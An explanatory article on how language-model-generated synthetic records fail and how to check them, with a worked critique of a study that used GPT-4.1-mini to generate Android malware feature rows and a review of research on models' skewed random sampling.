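# Quality failures in synthetic data generated by language models, and how to detect them

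## What synthetic records are and how they can fail

Synthetic data are records that a program makes up, rather than records collected from real people, files or events. Organisations use them where the real data are confidential, scarce or expensive. For example, a hospital cannot hand patient files to a class of students, and a software firm cannot try out a new product on a customer's sales ledger. Older generators learn the statistics of one real table and imitate it. A large language model, which is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to continue a text piece by piece, is easier to use because someone can describe the table in plain words and the model writes the rows. Each row usually looks fine on its own, but that is weak evidence about the batch, because many faults only show when one looks at hundreds of rows together or compares them with real ones.

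### One record and its parts

Here is an invented record for a surgical patient, in JSON, a plain-text format that puts named values inside braces:

```
{"case_id": 1042, "age": 61, "sex": "F", "height_cm": 160,
 "weight_kg": 64, "bmi": 25.0, "diabetes": "no", "transfusion": "no"}
```

A *record* is one generated row or one such object, with a value for each field. The *schema* is the list of fields a record must have, with the type and allowed values of each. Here, `age` might have to be a whole number from 18 to 89, and `sex` either "F" or "M". The field `case_id` is an *identifier*, a field whose value should be unique to each record. If the data will be used to train a program that predicts which patients will need blood during the operation, `transfusion` is the *label*, the field that holds a record's class or correct answer.

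The usual identifier for a computer file is a *hash*, a fixed-length string that a program computes from the file's contents. The common SHA-256 method produces 64 hexadecimal digits. A language model writing a synthetic record has no file to compute a hash from, so it generates 64 characters that look like one. The same invented hash can appear more than once, as happened in *LLM-Generated Samples for Android Malware Detection* (2025).

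*Reference data* are the real records that synthetic records are compared with. They can be compared by *marginal distribution*, which is how the values in one column are spread, regardless of the other columns, or by *joint distribution*, which is how the values in several columns occur together. A synthetic table can match the marginal distributions of height and weight but get their joint distribution wrong, for example if tall patients are no heavier than short ones.

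### Four ways of getting records from a language model

The easiest way to generate synthetic records is to prompt a model with only a description of the data. In *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets*, Barr, Quan and colleagues (2025) described 13 fields in words to OpenAI's GPT-4o and requested records for 6,166 surgical patients. In a second run, they added means, ranges and proportions from VitalDB, a real dataset from a hospital in Seoul, and the resulting columns were much closer to the real ones.

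A prompt can also contain example rows from a real table. In *TabGen-ICL*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that randomly chosen examples gave poorer data, so their method repeatedly picks real rows that represent what the generated data still lacks. Examples do not guarantee realistic relations between columns. In *Assessing Generative Models for Structured Data* (2025), generated columns looked right individually, but rows from an example-based prompt did not reproduce how pairs of columns relate.

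Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, here on the real rows themselves. *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* (2025) describes the best-known method, GReaT. It turns each row into text (something like "age is 61, sex is F"), shuffles the order of the fields and trains the model on the resulting sentences. The model then writes new rows one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The probability of a whole row is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each depending on the tokens before it:

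$$p(w_{1:T}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(w_t \mid w_{<t})$$

*Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (2025) points out that the columns of a table have no natural left-to-right order, so the order of the fields affects which relations the model is exposed to in training.

The remaining method is to have the model write code that generates the data. Nguyen, Schafft and colleagues (2025) describe such a system in *FASTGEN*. The model reads a description of each field, classifies the field as numerical, categorical or free text, and writes a short script that samples values for it. *FASTGEN* estimates that generating 100,000 records of one customer table would take 40 hours and cost $55 if the model wrote every record, but would take about four minutes and cost ten cents with scripts. The scripts also produced varied ID columns, whereas the model kept repeating itself when it wrote record by record. But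 because each field has its own script, related fields such as height and weight won't be correlated unless someone adds that relationship. The code can also have bugs. *Creation begins with understanding* (2026) documents one generator that reset its random numbers before every draw, so it returned only a few recurring pairs of values, and another that mostly copied its training data.

It can be hard to tell whether a language model wrote a batch of records directly or wrote a script that generated them. In Barr and colleagues' first run, the ages ran from 18 to 89 with a mean of 53.52, and the heights from 150 to 199 cm with a mean of 174.51. Both means are almost exactly at the midpoints of their ranges, and the yes/no fields split close to half and half. A script that picks every value with equal probability would produce this pattern, and the chat product may well have written and run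 one. Asking whoever made the batch is worthwhile because bugs in code and habits of a language model lead to different faults.

When the model writes the records itself, their distribution depends on how many it writes at once. In *batch generation* it writes many records in one response, while *independent requests* produce one record per call, with no memory shared between calls. In a batch, earlier records influence later ones, which can even out the spread of values or let it drift. Independent requests all start from the same prompt and tend to return the same few values. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 models for 1,000 numbers from each of 15 standard distributions. In batches, the median model passed a statistical test on 7% of the distributions. With independent requests, 10 of the 11 models passed on none. Generating single numbers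 is easier than generating whole patient records, though newer models may do better. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports another problem with batches: models asked for 1,024 values had trouble returning that many.

### Kinds of failure, and where each one shows

| Failure | Example | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed output | The closing brace is missing and no program can read the record | One record |
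| Missing field or label | The record has no `transfusion` value | One record |
| Implausible value | A patient is 210 years old | One record |
| Wrong label | A test item marks B as correct when the answer is C | One record, if a reader or a rule can work out the answer |
| Duplicate | Cases 1042 and 2210 differ only in their number | The whole set |
| Shifted marginal distribution | Half the patients have diabetes, against a tenth of real ones | Reference data |
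| Broken relation between columns | Tall patients weigh no more than short ones | Reference data, unless a known rule covers it |
| Copying of real records | A row matches a real patient in every field | Reference data |

Two records are *exact duplicates* if they agree in every field compared, so cases 1042 and 2210 are exact duplicates only if the comparison leaves out the case number. *Near-duplicates* differ trivially, for example by a kilogram in weight. A *hallucinated pattern* is a regularity in the synthetic data that neither the reference data nor the known facts support, such as a transfusion for every tenth patient on the list. It can affect one column or several, and it can't be detected from a single record. Data spread over several linked tables can fail in further ways, and *Beyond Marginals* (Gupta, Dey and Dwivedi, 2026) lists nine failure modes for such data.

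Synthetic records can pass basic checks and still differ greatly from real data. In the first run by Barr and colleagues, all 6,166 rows were complete, every category was an allowed one, and every body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) agreed with the height and weight beside it. But about 50% of the synthetic patients had diabetes, compared with 10% of the real patients in VitalDB, and 50% had received a transfusion, compared with 5%.

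The right-hand column of the table has exceptions, because knowledge of the subject can substitute for reference data. A surgeon could tell without VitalDB that 19% is too many synthetic patients to have in class 5 of the anaesthetists' six-point risk scale, which is for people who are not expected to survive without the operation. The body mass indices are also suspicious. They range from 11.4 to 66.2, the values produced by pairing the lightest weight in the table with the tallest height, and the heaviest weight with the shortest height. Barr and colleagues did not test relations between columns, but those extremes suggest that height and weight were only weakly related.

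Some relations are strict enough to check by rule. In database theory, a functional dependency exists when the value of one field, or of several together, determines the value of another. *Not All Features Deserve Attention* (2025) gives the example of a customer ID, which should not lead to several conflicting sets of personal details. Latitude and longitude likewise determine the US state, so a map is enough to check whether they match. In *Why LLMs Are Bad at Synthetic Table Generation*, Xu, Yousuf and colleagues (2024) used the GReaT method to fine-tune a small model on a table of US locations. The individual columns it generated scored 0.93 out of 1 for similarity to the real ones, yet 8.2% of the coordinates fell outside the state named in the same row.

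### The order of checks

The levels suggest an order, from checks that need one record to checks that need a second dataset:

1. Parse every record, and count how many came back.
2. Compare each record with the schema: fields, types, allowed values, label.
3. Search the set for duplicates and repeated identifiers. The same search against the reference data finds copies of real records.
4. Look for implausible values and invented patterns.
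5. Read a sample of the records and plot the columns.
6. Compare each column with its counterpart in the reference data.
7. Compare how the columns relate to one another and, if the data are for training a model, train one and test it on real records.

The next step is to decide whether to use the batch, repair it or generate a new one. The early checks come first partly because they take little effort, but mainly because the later checks depend on them. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) separates the share of outputs that parse from the share that also fit the schema, since a record can parse without fitting the schema. A column of ages can't be used in a statistical comparison while some are written as words, such as "sixty-one". Duplicates cause a less obvious problem. A test treats 1,000 rows as 1,000 separate observations,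 so if 300 are copies, its result will look more certain than it should.

### Two tools for comparison with real data

A statistical test starts from a *null hypothesis*, the assumption that there is no real difference, which here usually means that the synthetic and real values come from the same distribution. The *p-value* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. A small p-value is therefore evidence against the hypothesis, and Zhao and colleagues reject it when the p-value is below 0.01. For continuous values, they use the *Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test*, which is based on the largest gap between the two samples' cumulative distributions. A cumulative distribution gives the share of records at or below each value.

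A large p-value does not prove that two columns are alike. A test can miss a serious difference when there are few records, and it can give a tiny p-value for a trivial difference when there are very many. In their second run, Barr and colleagues took p-values above 0.05 as a sign that GPT-4o had reproduced the real data, and 12 of the 13 fields met that threshold. But one of the 12 is the case number, which simply counts the patients in both datasets. For the continuous fields, the test compared only means, so a column whose distribution had the wrong shape could pass. Most of the relevant means and proportions were also in the prompt, so the test mainly measured how well the output followed the prompt.

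*Train on synthetic, test on real* is a more practical check. The evaluator trains a model on the synthetic records, scores it on held-out real records, and compares the score with that of the same kind of model trained on real data. Gupta and colleagues divide the first score by the second and set the pass mark at 0.90. This is close to what a buyer of training data wants to know, but it covers one prediction task and may miss faults elsewhere in the table. In the US locations table of Xu and colleagues, the misplaced coordinates hardly affected the accuracy of a random forest (a standard prediction model), which was 99.84% after training on the synthetic rows and 99.95% after training on real ones.

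### When there are no reference data

Often no real records are available for comparison, which may be why someone wanted synthetic ones. Measures of distance from a real dataset then do not apply, as *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (2026) notes about its fictional companies. A reviewer can still check whether the records parse, match the schema, duplicate each other or break known rules. The reviewer can also compare them with published statistics, such as roughly how common diabetes is.

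In *Generating a Consistent Enterprise with Era by Eon*, Gruenbaum, Zavida and colleagues (2026) use code to generate company records, but their checks would also suit records from a language model. One check compares the finished columns of a database with its plan, which states the allowed values, the share of missing values and the intended distribution. Another uses a detector to search the records for signs that they were generated, such as evenly spaced timestamps or the same number of support tickets for every customer. The detector flagged 55.2% of the records from an early version of the generator and none from the revised one. They caution that a clean result covers only the patterns in the detector. The zero is also weaker evidence than it seems because they had tuned the generator against the same detector.

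Their test for relations between columns shuffles every column independently, which keeps each column's values but destroys any link between columns, and then trains a classifier to tell the original rows from the shuffled ones. If the classifier cannot tell them apart, the columns are probably unrelated, but success shows only that some relation exists. The first table of Barr and colleagues would probably pass easily, because shuffling would separate each body mass index from its height and weight. The test would then miss the apparent lack of any link between height and weight.

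Without real data, nobody can tell whether a relation between columns has the right strength, or whether a column has the right spread if nobody has published a figure for it. Copied records are even harder to detect. Someone who supplied example rows or fine-tuned a model can search the output for those rows. But if the prompt contained only a description, any copied record would have to come from the model's original training text, which outsiders can seldom search.

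## A worked case: synthetic records of Android malware

Many of these faults appeared in one small study at the University of Brighton. *LLM-Generated Samples for Android Malware Detection* came out as a preprint in September 2025 and, with some changes, in the journal *Digital* in January 2026. Its two authors wanted more training data for programs that detect malicious Android apps, because some families of malware have few known examples. The language model wrote table rows describing how malicious apps behave, not the malware itself, and the researchers trained detectors on those rows.

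The real rows came from *KronoDroid*, a public dataset of Android apps from 2008 to 2020. Each row describes one app in 489 columns. Some columns hold facts about the app's file, such as whether it asks for permission to send text messages. Others count its system calls, the requests a running program makes to the operating system. The researchers used the version recorded on a real phone, which has 41,382 malicious and 36,755 benign apps. They picked three malware families from it. BankBot (1,297 apps) steals banking logins, and Locker (1,846) locks the screen for ransom. Airpush (7,775) is a mixed family of hidden advertising software and apps that secretly send text messages.

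### Getting usable records out of the model

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 50 real rows each from BankBot and Locker, with one pass over the data. They estimated that using all 1,297 BankBot rows would cost $74.21, and chose the smaller sample to save money. For Airpush they used 150 rows and three passes.

The first attempt used CSV, which writes each row as a line of comma-separated values. The output had anywhere from 179 to more than 7,000 columns. The fine-tuned model also invented columns with names like those of real ones. KronoDroid labels some obscure system calls SYS_300, SYS_301 and so on, which is an easy series to continue. Switching to JSON fixed the structure, probably because JSON puts each field's name beside its value, so the model does not have to keep its place in a line of several hundred numbers.

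Then the model began returning identical records. Each fine-tuning example had contained instructions with the schema and valid ranges, a request for a single record, and the record itself. If the researchers generated data in the same way, each request was independent of the others, which would explain the repetition. They got more variety by adding an example record to the prompt and rewording it with OpenAI's prompt optimisation tool. Because they made both changes, it is hard to tell which one helped. Adding an example can also make new records resemble it, and the researchers don't report checking for copies of the example or of the 50 training rows.

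### Faults in the finished records

The researchers kept 392 synthetic records for BankBot and 301 for Locker after removing 12 duplicates. They give no count for Airpush. They also discarded malformed records without reporting how many, so the model's failure rate is unknown.

Some of the retained records were still faulty. The same SHA-256 hash appeared in more than one record, and some hashes had implausible runs of zeros. Other records lacked a value for `AppType`, the label, which should have been 1 (for malware) in every synthetic record. The prompt had explicitly asked for unique, labelled records with no empty values. The paper does not report how many records had these faults.

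The researchers argue that none of this affected their results, since there were few duplicates and the classifiers did not use the label as an input. This is mostly right for the missing labels. Every synthetic record was meant to be malware, so the researchers could supply the label themselves. They could not have done so if the model had written malicious and benign apps in one batch. The omissions are also a reason to check the other fields, since a model that skips one required field may skip more. Such gaps would have been easy to overlook here, because the researchers replaced "None" with zero in columns that count an app's components. This made an app with no background services look the same as one whose number of services was missing.

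The repeated hashes are more worrying. A hash identifies one file, so two records that share a hash should describe the same app. If their other values also nearly agree, the records are near-duplicates. Removing the hash column stops a classifier from learning the hashes, but it leaves any near-duplicates in the data. The search for duplicates may also have missed records that differ only in their hash, if it compared the hash column. The paper does not say whether it did.

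### What the two versions checked

The preprint's evidence that the records were realistic was one author's visual inspection. The researchers stated that they had not run a KS test or principal component analysis (PCA), which condenses many columns into a few that keep as much of the variation as possible. Someone looking through the records can easily notice a hash full of zeros, but is unlikely to notice that a system call occurs twice as often as it should in a table with hundreds of columns.

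The journal version describes three new checks. The first measures how far each synthetic record is from its nearest real neighbours and compares this with the usual distance between real records. The second, maximum mean discrepancy, measures the difference between two whole datasets, and a permutation test checks whether chance could explain it. The third is a set of PCA plots, one per family, with real and synthetic records on the same axes.

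However, the paper gives only plots, with no p-value and no values for the distances or the discrepancy, and the text states no conclusion from them. Two clouds of points can overlap in a two-dimensional plot and still be far apart in the dimensions it leaves out. The journal version lists assessing fidelity with statistical tests as future work. It better describes what to check, but it adds almost no evidence about these particular records.

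### Training detectors on the records

The main evidence is how well the records work as training data. The researchers removed identifiers, labels and other metadata, dropped 87 columns that were mostly zeros, and trained five kinds of classifier on the remaining 387. They did this in three ways:

- With real data only, they trained on 80% of the malicious and benign apps and tested on the other 20%.
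- With augmented data, they pooled the real and synthetic malware, added benign apps, and split the pool 80/20 in the same way.
- With synthetic malware only, they trained on synthetic malware and real benign apps, then tested on real apps of both kinds.

The table gives the results for k-nearest neighbours, a method that classifies an app by the labels of the most similar apps in the training data. Accuracy is the share of test apps that the classifier got right, and recall is the share of the malware that it caught. Every test set was half malicious and half benign, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.5.

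| Family | Measure | Real only | Real + synthetic | Synthetic malware only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankBot | Accuracy | 0.992 | 0.991 | 0.736 |
| | Recall | 0.992 | 0.982 | 0.481 |
| Locker | Accuracy | 0.972 | 0.970 | 0.512 |
| | Recall | 0.969 | 0.980 | 0.054 |
| Airpush | Accuracy | 0.979 | 0.979 | 0.893 |
| | Recall | 0.973 | 0.975 | 0.785 |

Synthetic malware alone was a poor substitute for real malware, especially for Locker, where the random forest did even worse than k-nearest neighbours. The random forest's published rates correspond to catching 7 of 923 malicious apps and wrongly flagging 6 benign ones.

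The comparison somewhat favors the real data, because the real-only BankBot detector trained on about 1,000 malicious apps and the synthetic-only one on at most 392 records. A real training set of the same size would have been a better baseline. Training a detector directly on the 50 real rows used for fine-tuning would also have been useful, because if it performed as well as the detector trained on the 392 synthetic records, the language model would have added nothing.

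A smaller problem favours the synthetic data. The published BankBot rates fit a test set with 649 malicious apps, half of all 1,297, so the researchers seem to have drawn the test apps from a pool that still included the 50 fine-tuning rows. About 25 of those rows would then have ended up in the test set, too few to change the overall result.

The authors suggest that Airpush did better because the family was larger and the fine-tuning more extensive. That may be true, but Airpush differed from the others in family, number of training rows, number of passes and perhaps number of synthetic records. Fine-tuning on 50 and then on 150 rows of the same family would have separated some of these explanations.

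### Why the augmented results say little

The authors conclude that adding synthetic records keeps performance high, with a slight loss. But the detectors trained only on real records were already close to perfect, so extra data could hardly improve them. Malware families with few known examples motivated the study, and the authors acknowledge that they have not tested whether synthetic records help with those families.

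The augmented test set also contained synthetic records, because the researchers mixed real and synthetic malware before splitting the data. By the stated counts, synthetic records made up 23% of the BankBot malware and 14% of the Locker malware, and a random split would put similar shares in the test set. A high score could therefore come partly from recognising synthetic malware rather than real malware. If k-nearest neighbours caught every synthetic BankBot record in the test set, all its misses would be real apps, and its recall on real malware would be about 97.7% instead of the reported 98.2%. Training on real data alone gave a recall of 99.2%. The distortion is small here but could be large in a batch with more synthetic records. Splitting the real data first and adding synthetic records only to the training set would avoid it.

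The researchers compared hashes of the feature rows to make sure no row appeared in both training and test data. This catches exact duplicates but misses near-duplicates, which a language model is likely to produce when it repeats itself.

Across the five classifiers and three families, adding synthetic records lowered accuracy in ten comparisons, raised it in four and left it unchanged in one, so the slight loss is less regular than the paper suggests when it says that augmented results "consistently fall short" of real-only ones. The random forest on Locker improved from 0.982 to 0.991, but most of that gain came from fewer false alarms on a different random draw of benign apps. The researchers fixed no random seed and report a single run of each experiment, so differences of this size may be due to chance. The printed confidence intervals do not resolve this, and at least one is wrong,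 because the accuracy for k-nearest neighbours on real Locker data is 0.972 while its interval runs from 0.985 to 1.000.

### Malware, or marks of synthesis?

The synthetic-only experiment has a more basic problem. In its training data, every malicious row was synthetic and every benign row was real, so a classifier could separate the two classes perfectly by learning to recognise text from GPT-4.1-mini, without learning anything about malware. The paper does not test for this shortcut, so it is an inference from the design. The researchers also chose each classifier's settings by its accuracy on held-out parts of the training data, where the shortcut would work just as well.

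Research on images has found this kind of shortcut. In *Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut for Training-Free Generative Replay-based Class Incremental Learning* (2026), a classifier learned groups of image classes one after another, with generated images standing in for the older groups and real photographs for the newest. When the researchers then showed it real photographs from the older groups, it tended to assign them to the newest group, the only one for which it had seen real images. Their explanation is that an image generator adds its own artefacts to everything it makes. In simplified form, if $z_{\text{ideal}}$ is a perfect representation of a class and $A$ stands for the artefacts, then

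$$z_{\text{synthetic}} = z_{\text{ideal}} + A, \qquad z_{\text{real}} \approx z_{\text{ideal}} + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is ordinary variation. Because $A$ depends on the generator and not on the class, it is a reliable sign that an image is synthetic. *Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?* (2026) warns of the same risk when synthetic scans join real ones in training, and notes that it grows with the synthetic share.

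Synthetic table rows can have such marks too. In *Generating Realistic Tabular Data with Large Language Models* (2024), a classifier trained to spot synthetic rows detected more than 92% of the rows from earlier methods and 73% of those from the paper's own method, which uses a language model. In the malware records, the marks might be too many round numbers or too little variation in the system calls.

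A detector that relied on such marks would classify nearly every real app as benign, so it would raise few false alarms and miss most of the malware, as happened with BankBot and Locker. But the same result would be expected under the paper's explanation, that the synthetic records cover only part of the real variety.

The paper also reports the ROC AUC, which helps to tell the explanations apart. This is the probability that a detector gives a random malicious app a higher score than a random benign one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. A detector that had learned only marks of synthesis should have an AUC of around 0.5 on real apps, since none of them has those marks. The random forest reached 0.983 on BankBot, so it had evidently learned something that distinguishes real BankBot apps from benign ones, even though it caught only 39% of those BankBot apps. It also raised no false alarms,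 so a lower cut-off for calling an app malicious would probably have caught many more. The researchers had set aside real validation data that they could have used to choose a lower cut-off, but they do not report doing so.

For Locker, however, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.384 and the neural network 0.348, so both tended to rate real Locker apps as *less* suspicious than benign ones. Neither model had learned from the synthetic records what makes a Locker app malicious. Either a shortcut or synthetic records that were wrong about Locker could explain this.

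One way to find out would be to generate benign records with the same model, so that being synthetic no longer reveals the class. *Knowledge-to-Data* (Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design for Wi-Fi traffic. The researchers had four language models generate both normal and attack traffic, trained classifiers on the synthetic data alone, and tested them on real traffic. The best F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.956 out of 1. This does not show that removing the shortcut would have fixed the malware detectors, because the Wi-Fi prompts also contained detailed statistical rules derived from 100,000 real rows.

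Real data can have the same problem if the classes come from different places. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) combined 10,000 benign apps from Google Play with 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese app stores. When the malicious apps were replaced with malicious apps from Google Play, one well-known detector's recall fell from 0.964 to 0.846, while its accuracy fell only from 0.994 to 0.980. One of the five strongest signs of a benign app had been the address play.google.com, so the detector had partly learned where apps came from.

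This matters for the Brighton study because KronoDroid also ties its labels to sources. According to *VOLTRON* (2025), another malware study, KronoDroid counts an app as benign only if it comes from a trusted source and no antivirus scanner flags it, while its malware comes from known malware collections. Differences between the collections, such as the age of the apps, may therefore partly explain the near-perfect real-only scores. *VOLTRON* also removed apps that KronoDroid listed as both malicious and benign, and kept only one version of each app. The Brighton paper mentions neither step, so different versions of the same app may have appeared in its training and test data.

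## Why language models repeat values and miss the distribution they are asked for

Software picks each piece of text at random, using odds set by the language model. For a request such as "generate a random patient", those odds are usually very uneven, which explains the identical records in the Brighton study.

### How a model produces one value

For a given prompt, a language model assigns a score, called a *logit*, to every token in its vocabulary. Sampling software turns the scores into probabilities:

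$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $T$ is the *temperature*, a setting the user can often choose. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures make the most likely tokens more likely still, and higher ones make the probabilities more even.

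If a prompt asks a model to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, repeated calls will give that split only if the model assigns probabilities of about 0.7 and 0.3 to the two tokens. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested such a prompt on OpenAI's GPT-4o. A's logit was 14.75 higher than B's, which makes A about 2.5 million times as likely. When they left the percentages out of the prompt, the gap was 6.5, so asking for a 70/30 split made the answers more lopsided.

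Raising the temperature can't fix this. Turning a gap of 14.75 into a 70/30 split would take a temperature of $14.75 / \ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 17$, and OpenAI's interface allows at most 2. Even at 2, B would appear about once in 1,600 calls. Higher temperatures also make invalid tokens more likely. At a temperature of 1.2, GPT-4o returned garbled batches for three of the 15 distributions that Zhao and colleagues tested. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* tested temperatures as high as 10, and the numbers still failed statistical tests while more responses became impossible to parse.

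A number may take several tokens, whose probabilities multiply as they do for a whole row. If a model writes digits separately, the probability that it answers 17 is

$$P(17) = p(\text{1}) \times p(\text{7} \mid \text{1}) \times p(\text{stop} \mid \text{17})$$

The last factor is needed because an answer that starts with 1 could be 1, 17 or 170. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated these products for models with public weights, which gives the probability of each answer without the noise of repeated sampling. Google's small model gemma-3-4b gave 17 a probability of 0.9996 when asked for a random integer from 1 to 30.

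Ansari also checked whether the sampling software caused the unevenness, since it often discards the least likely tokens before it draws. He measured unevenness by *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities and can be read as the share of probability on the wrong values. Discarding unlikely tokens typically added only 0.035 to this distance, which was already 0.966 for gemma-3-4b, almost the maximum for 30 integers.

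### Many calls or one long list

Someone who sends the same prompt 1,000 times gets 1,000 draws from one fixed set of probabilities, the model's own for that prompt. More calls give a better picture of those probabilities, but they don't bring the values closer to the distribution in the request. Zhao and colleagues write the expected error after $N$ calls as

$$\mathcal{E}(N) = \Delta + O(N^{-1/2})$$

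The error is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that values would have to move for the sample to match the target. The first term, $\Delta$, is the distance between the model's distribution and the requested one, and more calls do not reduce it. The second term is sampling noise, which shrinks as $N$ grows.

In a batch, the model's earlier values are part of the text it continues, so they change the odds of the next one. Several 42s already on the list can make another less likely. This evens out the values, but it also creates patterns in their order. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* reports that when Gemini 2.5 Pro was shown all its previous values, each new value differed from the recent ones more often than chance would predict. In one batch of digits, the sequence repeated every ten values, which a count of the digits would not have revealed.

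For long batches, Zhao and colleagues divide the change in error into two parts. *Correction* is the largest improvement so far over the shortest list tested, and *drift* is how far the error has risen again from its lowest point:

$$\mathcal{E}(N) = \mathcal{E}(N_0) - \text{Corr}(N) + \text{Drift}(N)$$

For example, if the error is 0.30 for 50 values, falls to 0.10 for 300 and rises to 0.25 for 2,000, the correction is 0.20 and the drift is 0.15. The equation is true by definition, so it describes a pattern without explaining it. The researchers looked for this pattern in lists of 50 to 2,000 values from DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2. The error fell at first, then rose steadily once the lists passed about 1,000 values. They also report a slight rise for independent requests, which is odd because requests with no shared memory can't influence one another, and their formula predicts no rise.

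Splitting a job into many short batches avoids long-range drift but brings back the problem of repeated prompts. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for lists of 20 values. The proportions in each list were close to the requested ones, but the values came in nearly the same order every time, so 50 such lists would look like one list copied 50 times.

### The January 2026 audit

Zhao and colleagues' audit covered GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and eight models with public weights, from companies including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta. The 15 distributions included a weighted coin toss, the normal distribution, and distributions such as the Cauchy, in which extreme values are common. The models wrote all 1,000 values per distribution without running code.

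For the KS test, the researchers compared the values with 1,000 generated by standard statistical software. For discrete distributions, such as counts, they used the *chi-square test*, which compares how often each value occurs with how often it should. At their threshold of 0.01, a genuine random number generator would fail about one test in 100. With samples of this size, the KS test rejects when the two cumulative distributions differ by more than about 7 percentage points at any point, so a failure reflects a meaningful difference.

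In batches, GPT-4o did best, passing 6 of the 15 distributions, while the median model passed one and three models passed none. GPT-5.2 passed only two, so a newer model isn't necessarily better at this. With independent requests, the only pass was Llama 4 Scout's on the coin toss, where 70% of tosses should come up 1. Six of the other models were about as far from 70% as a model that returns 1 on every call.

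The protocol made a large difference when GPT-4o was asked for numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Wasserstein distance between its numbers and the target distribution was 0.02 in a batch and 0.16 with independent requests. A model that always answered 0.5 would have a distance of 0.25.

In the paper's tests on batches, the 11 models together passed 11 of 33 tests on the simplest group of distributions, 1 of 44 on the middle group and 6 of 88 on the most complex. The simplest group was clearly easier, but the most complex was no harder than the middle one, so these counts only partly support the paper's claim that models do steadily worse as distributions become more complex.

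In an extra experiment, which is closer to generating whole records, the researchers asked three models for pairs of numbers with a correlation of 0.5. When the models generated pairs in batches, all three passed the test on the second number overall, but failed it when the researchers looked only at pairs whose first number was positive. A batch of synthetic patient records could likewise have realistic weights overall but the wrong weights for tall patients.

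Six of the models also wrote 1,000 multiple-choice medical questions each, one per call. The prompt told them to spread the correct answers evenly over A, B, C and D, and all six failed. GPT-4o put the correct answer at B in 46.8% of questions and at D in 5.5%, while GPT-OSS-120B put it at C in 54.6% and at A in 4.5%. A student who always chose B would score almost 47% on GPT-4o's questions. A model that writes one question per call can't balance the answers because it has no access to the other questions. Shuffling the options with a script would fix this fault.

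The other practical task was to write an image-generator prompt describing a person in a coat. The request gave exact targets for sex, ethnicity, height and coat colour, partly from US census figures.

| Attribute | Requested | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 49.5% | 75.0% | 31.7% | 2.8% |
| Hispanic | 20.0% | 0.0% | 6.5% | 42.9% |
| Asian | 6.5% | 33.5% | 17.0% | 4.7% |
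| Standard deviation of height | 10 cm | 3.0 cm | 0.9 cm | 1.5 cm |
| Green coat | 14.3% | 54% | 96% | 55% |

The errors in sex and ethnicity went in different directions, so no single social bias explains them. For height, all six models had a mean within a few centimetres of the requested 169 cm but far too little variation, so a reviewer who checked only the average would miss the fault. When the researchers asked for one attribute at a time, 19 of 20 tests failed, so handling four attributes at once was not the main difficulty.

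### Favourite numbers

In July 2026, Jang and colleagues reported asking GPT-4o 200 times for a uniform random integer from 1 to 100. It answered 42 in 155 calls (77.5%), whereas a uniform draw would produce each number about twice. Only 15 different values appeared, compared with an expected 87 or so. If synthetic records were filled in this way, two records picked at random would share a value at least 60% of the time, instead of 1%.

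When told not to use 42, the model never did, but it answered 37 in 52% of calls, which would be 104 of 200 records. Forbidding a repeated value therefore tends to produce another repeated value. When asked for a number between 1 and 10, GPT-4o answered 7 in 97% of calls, and its decimals between 0 and 1 all fell between 0.27 and 0.76.

The same request for an integer from 1 to 100 gave different favourites in different models:

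| Model | Most common answer | Share of 200 calls | Different values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 77.5% | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 18 |

GPT-5.4 was much better than the rest, though 73 still came up about 22 times instead of twice.

Ansari found that models share some patterns even when the numbers they return most often differ. Open-weight models trained as chat assistants almost never returned the lowest or highest number in the range. They also almost never returned multiples of 10 when the range was 1 to 100. A column of supposedly random whole numbers from 1 to 100 is therefore suspicious if it contains no 1, 50 or 100, even if no value repeats unusually often.

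Other tests of recent models have given mixed results. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.5 chose integers from -10 to 10 almost uniformly when the prompt was in English, but gave a single answer when it was in Chinese. Most models did well with four-digit PINs, which have 10,000 options, and Qwen 3.6 came close to uniform in both languages. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* tested Gemini models by asking them 1,024 times to pick one of four servers with equal probability. Gemini 3.1 Pro picked A or D in about 0.3% of calls, and Gemini 3.5 Flash picked one particular server in only about 0.1%. Later models may do better, but results depend so much on the wording and the range that it is worth testing the actual prompt. Sending it 200 times and counting the answers is enough to reveal an overused answer like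 42.

The order of the options also affects which one the model chooses. When the prompt listed "left, right, up, down, fire", the most common choice was "up". When "up" and "down" came first, "left" and "right" became the most common. A generator that always lists the allowed values of a field in the same order may therefore favour some values because of their position in the list.

### Proposed causes

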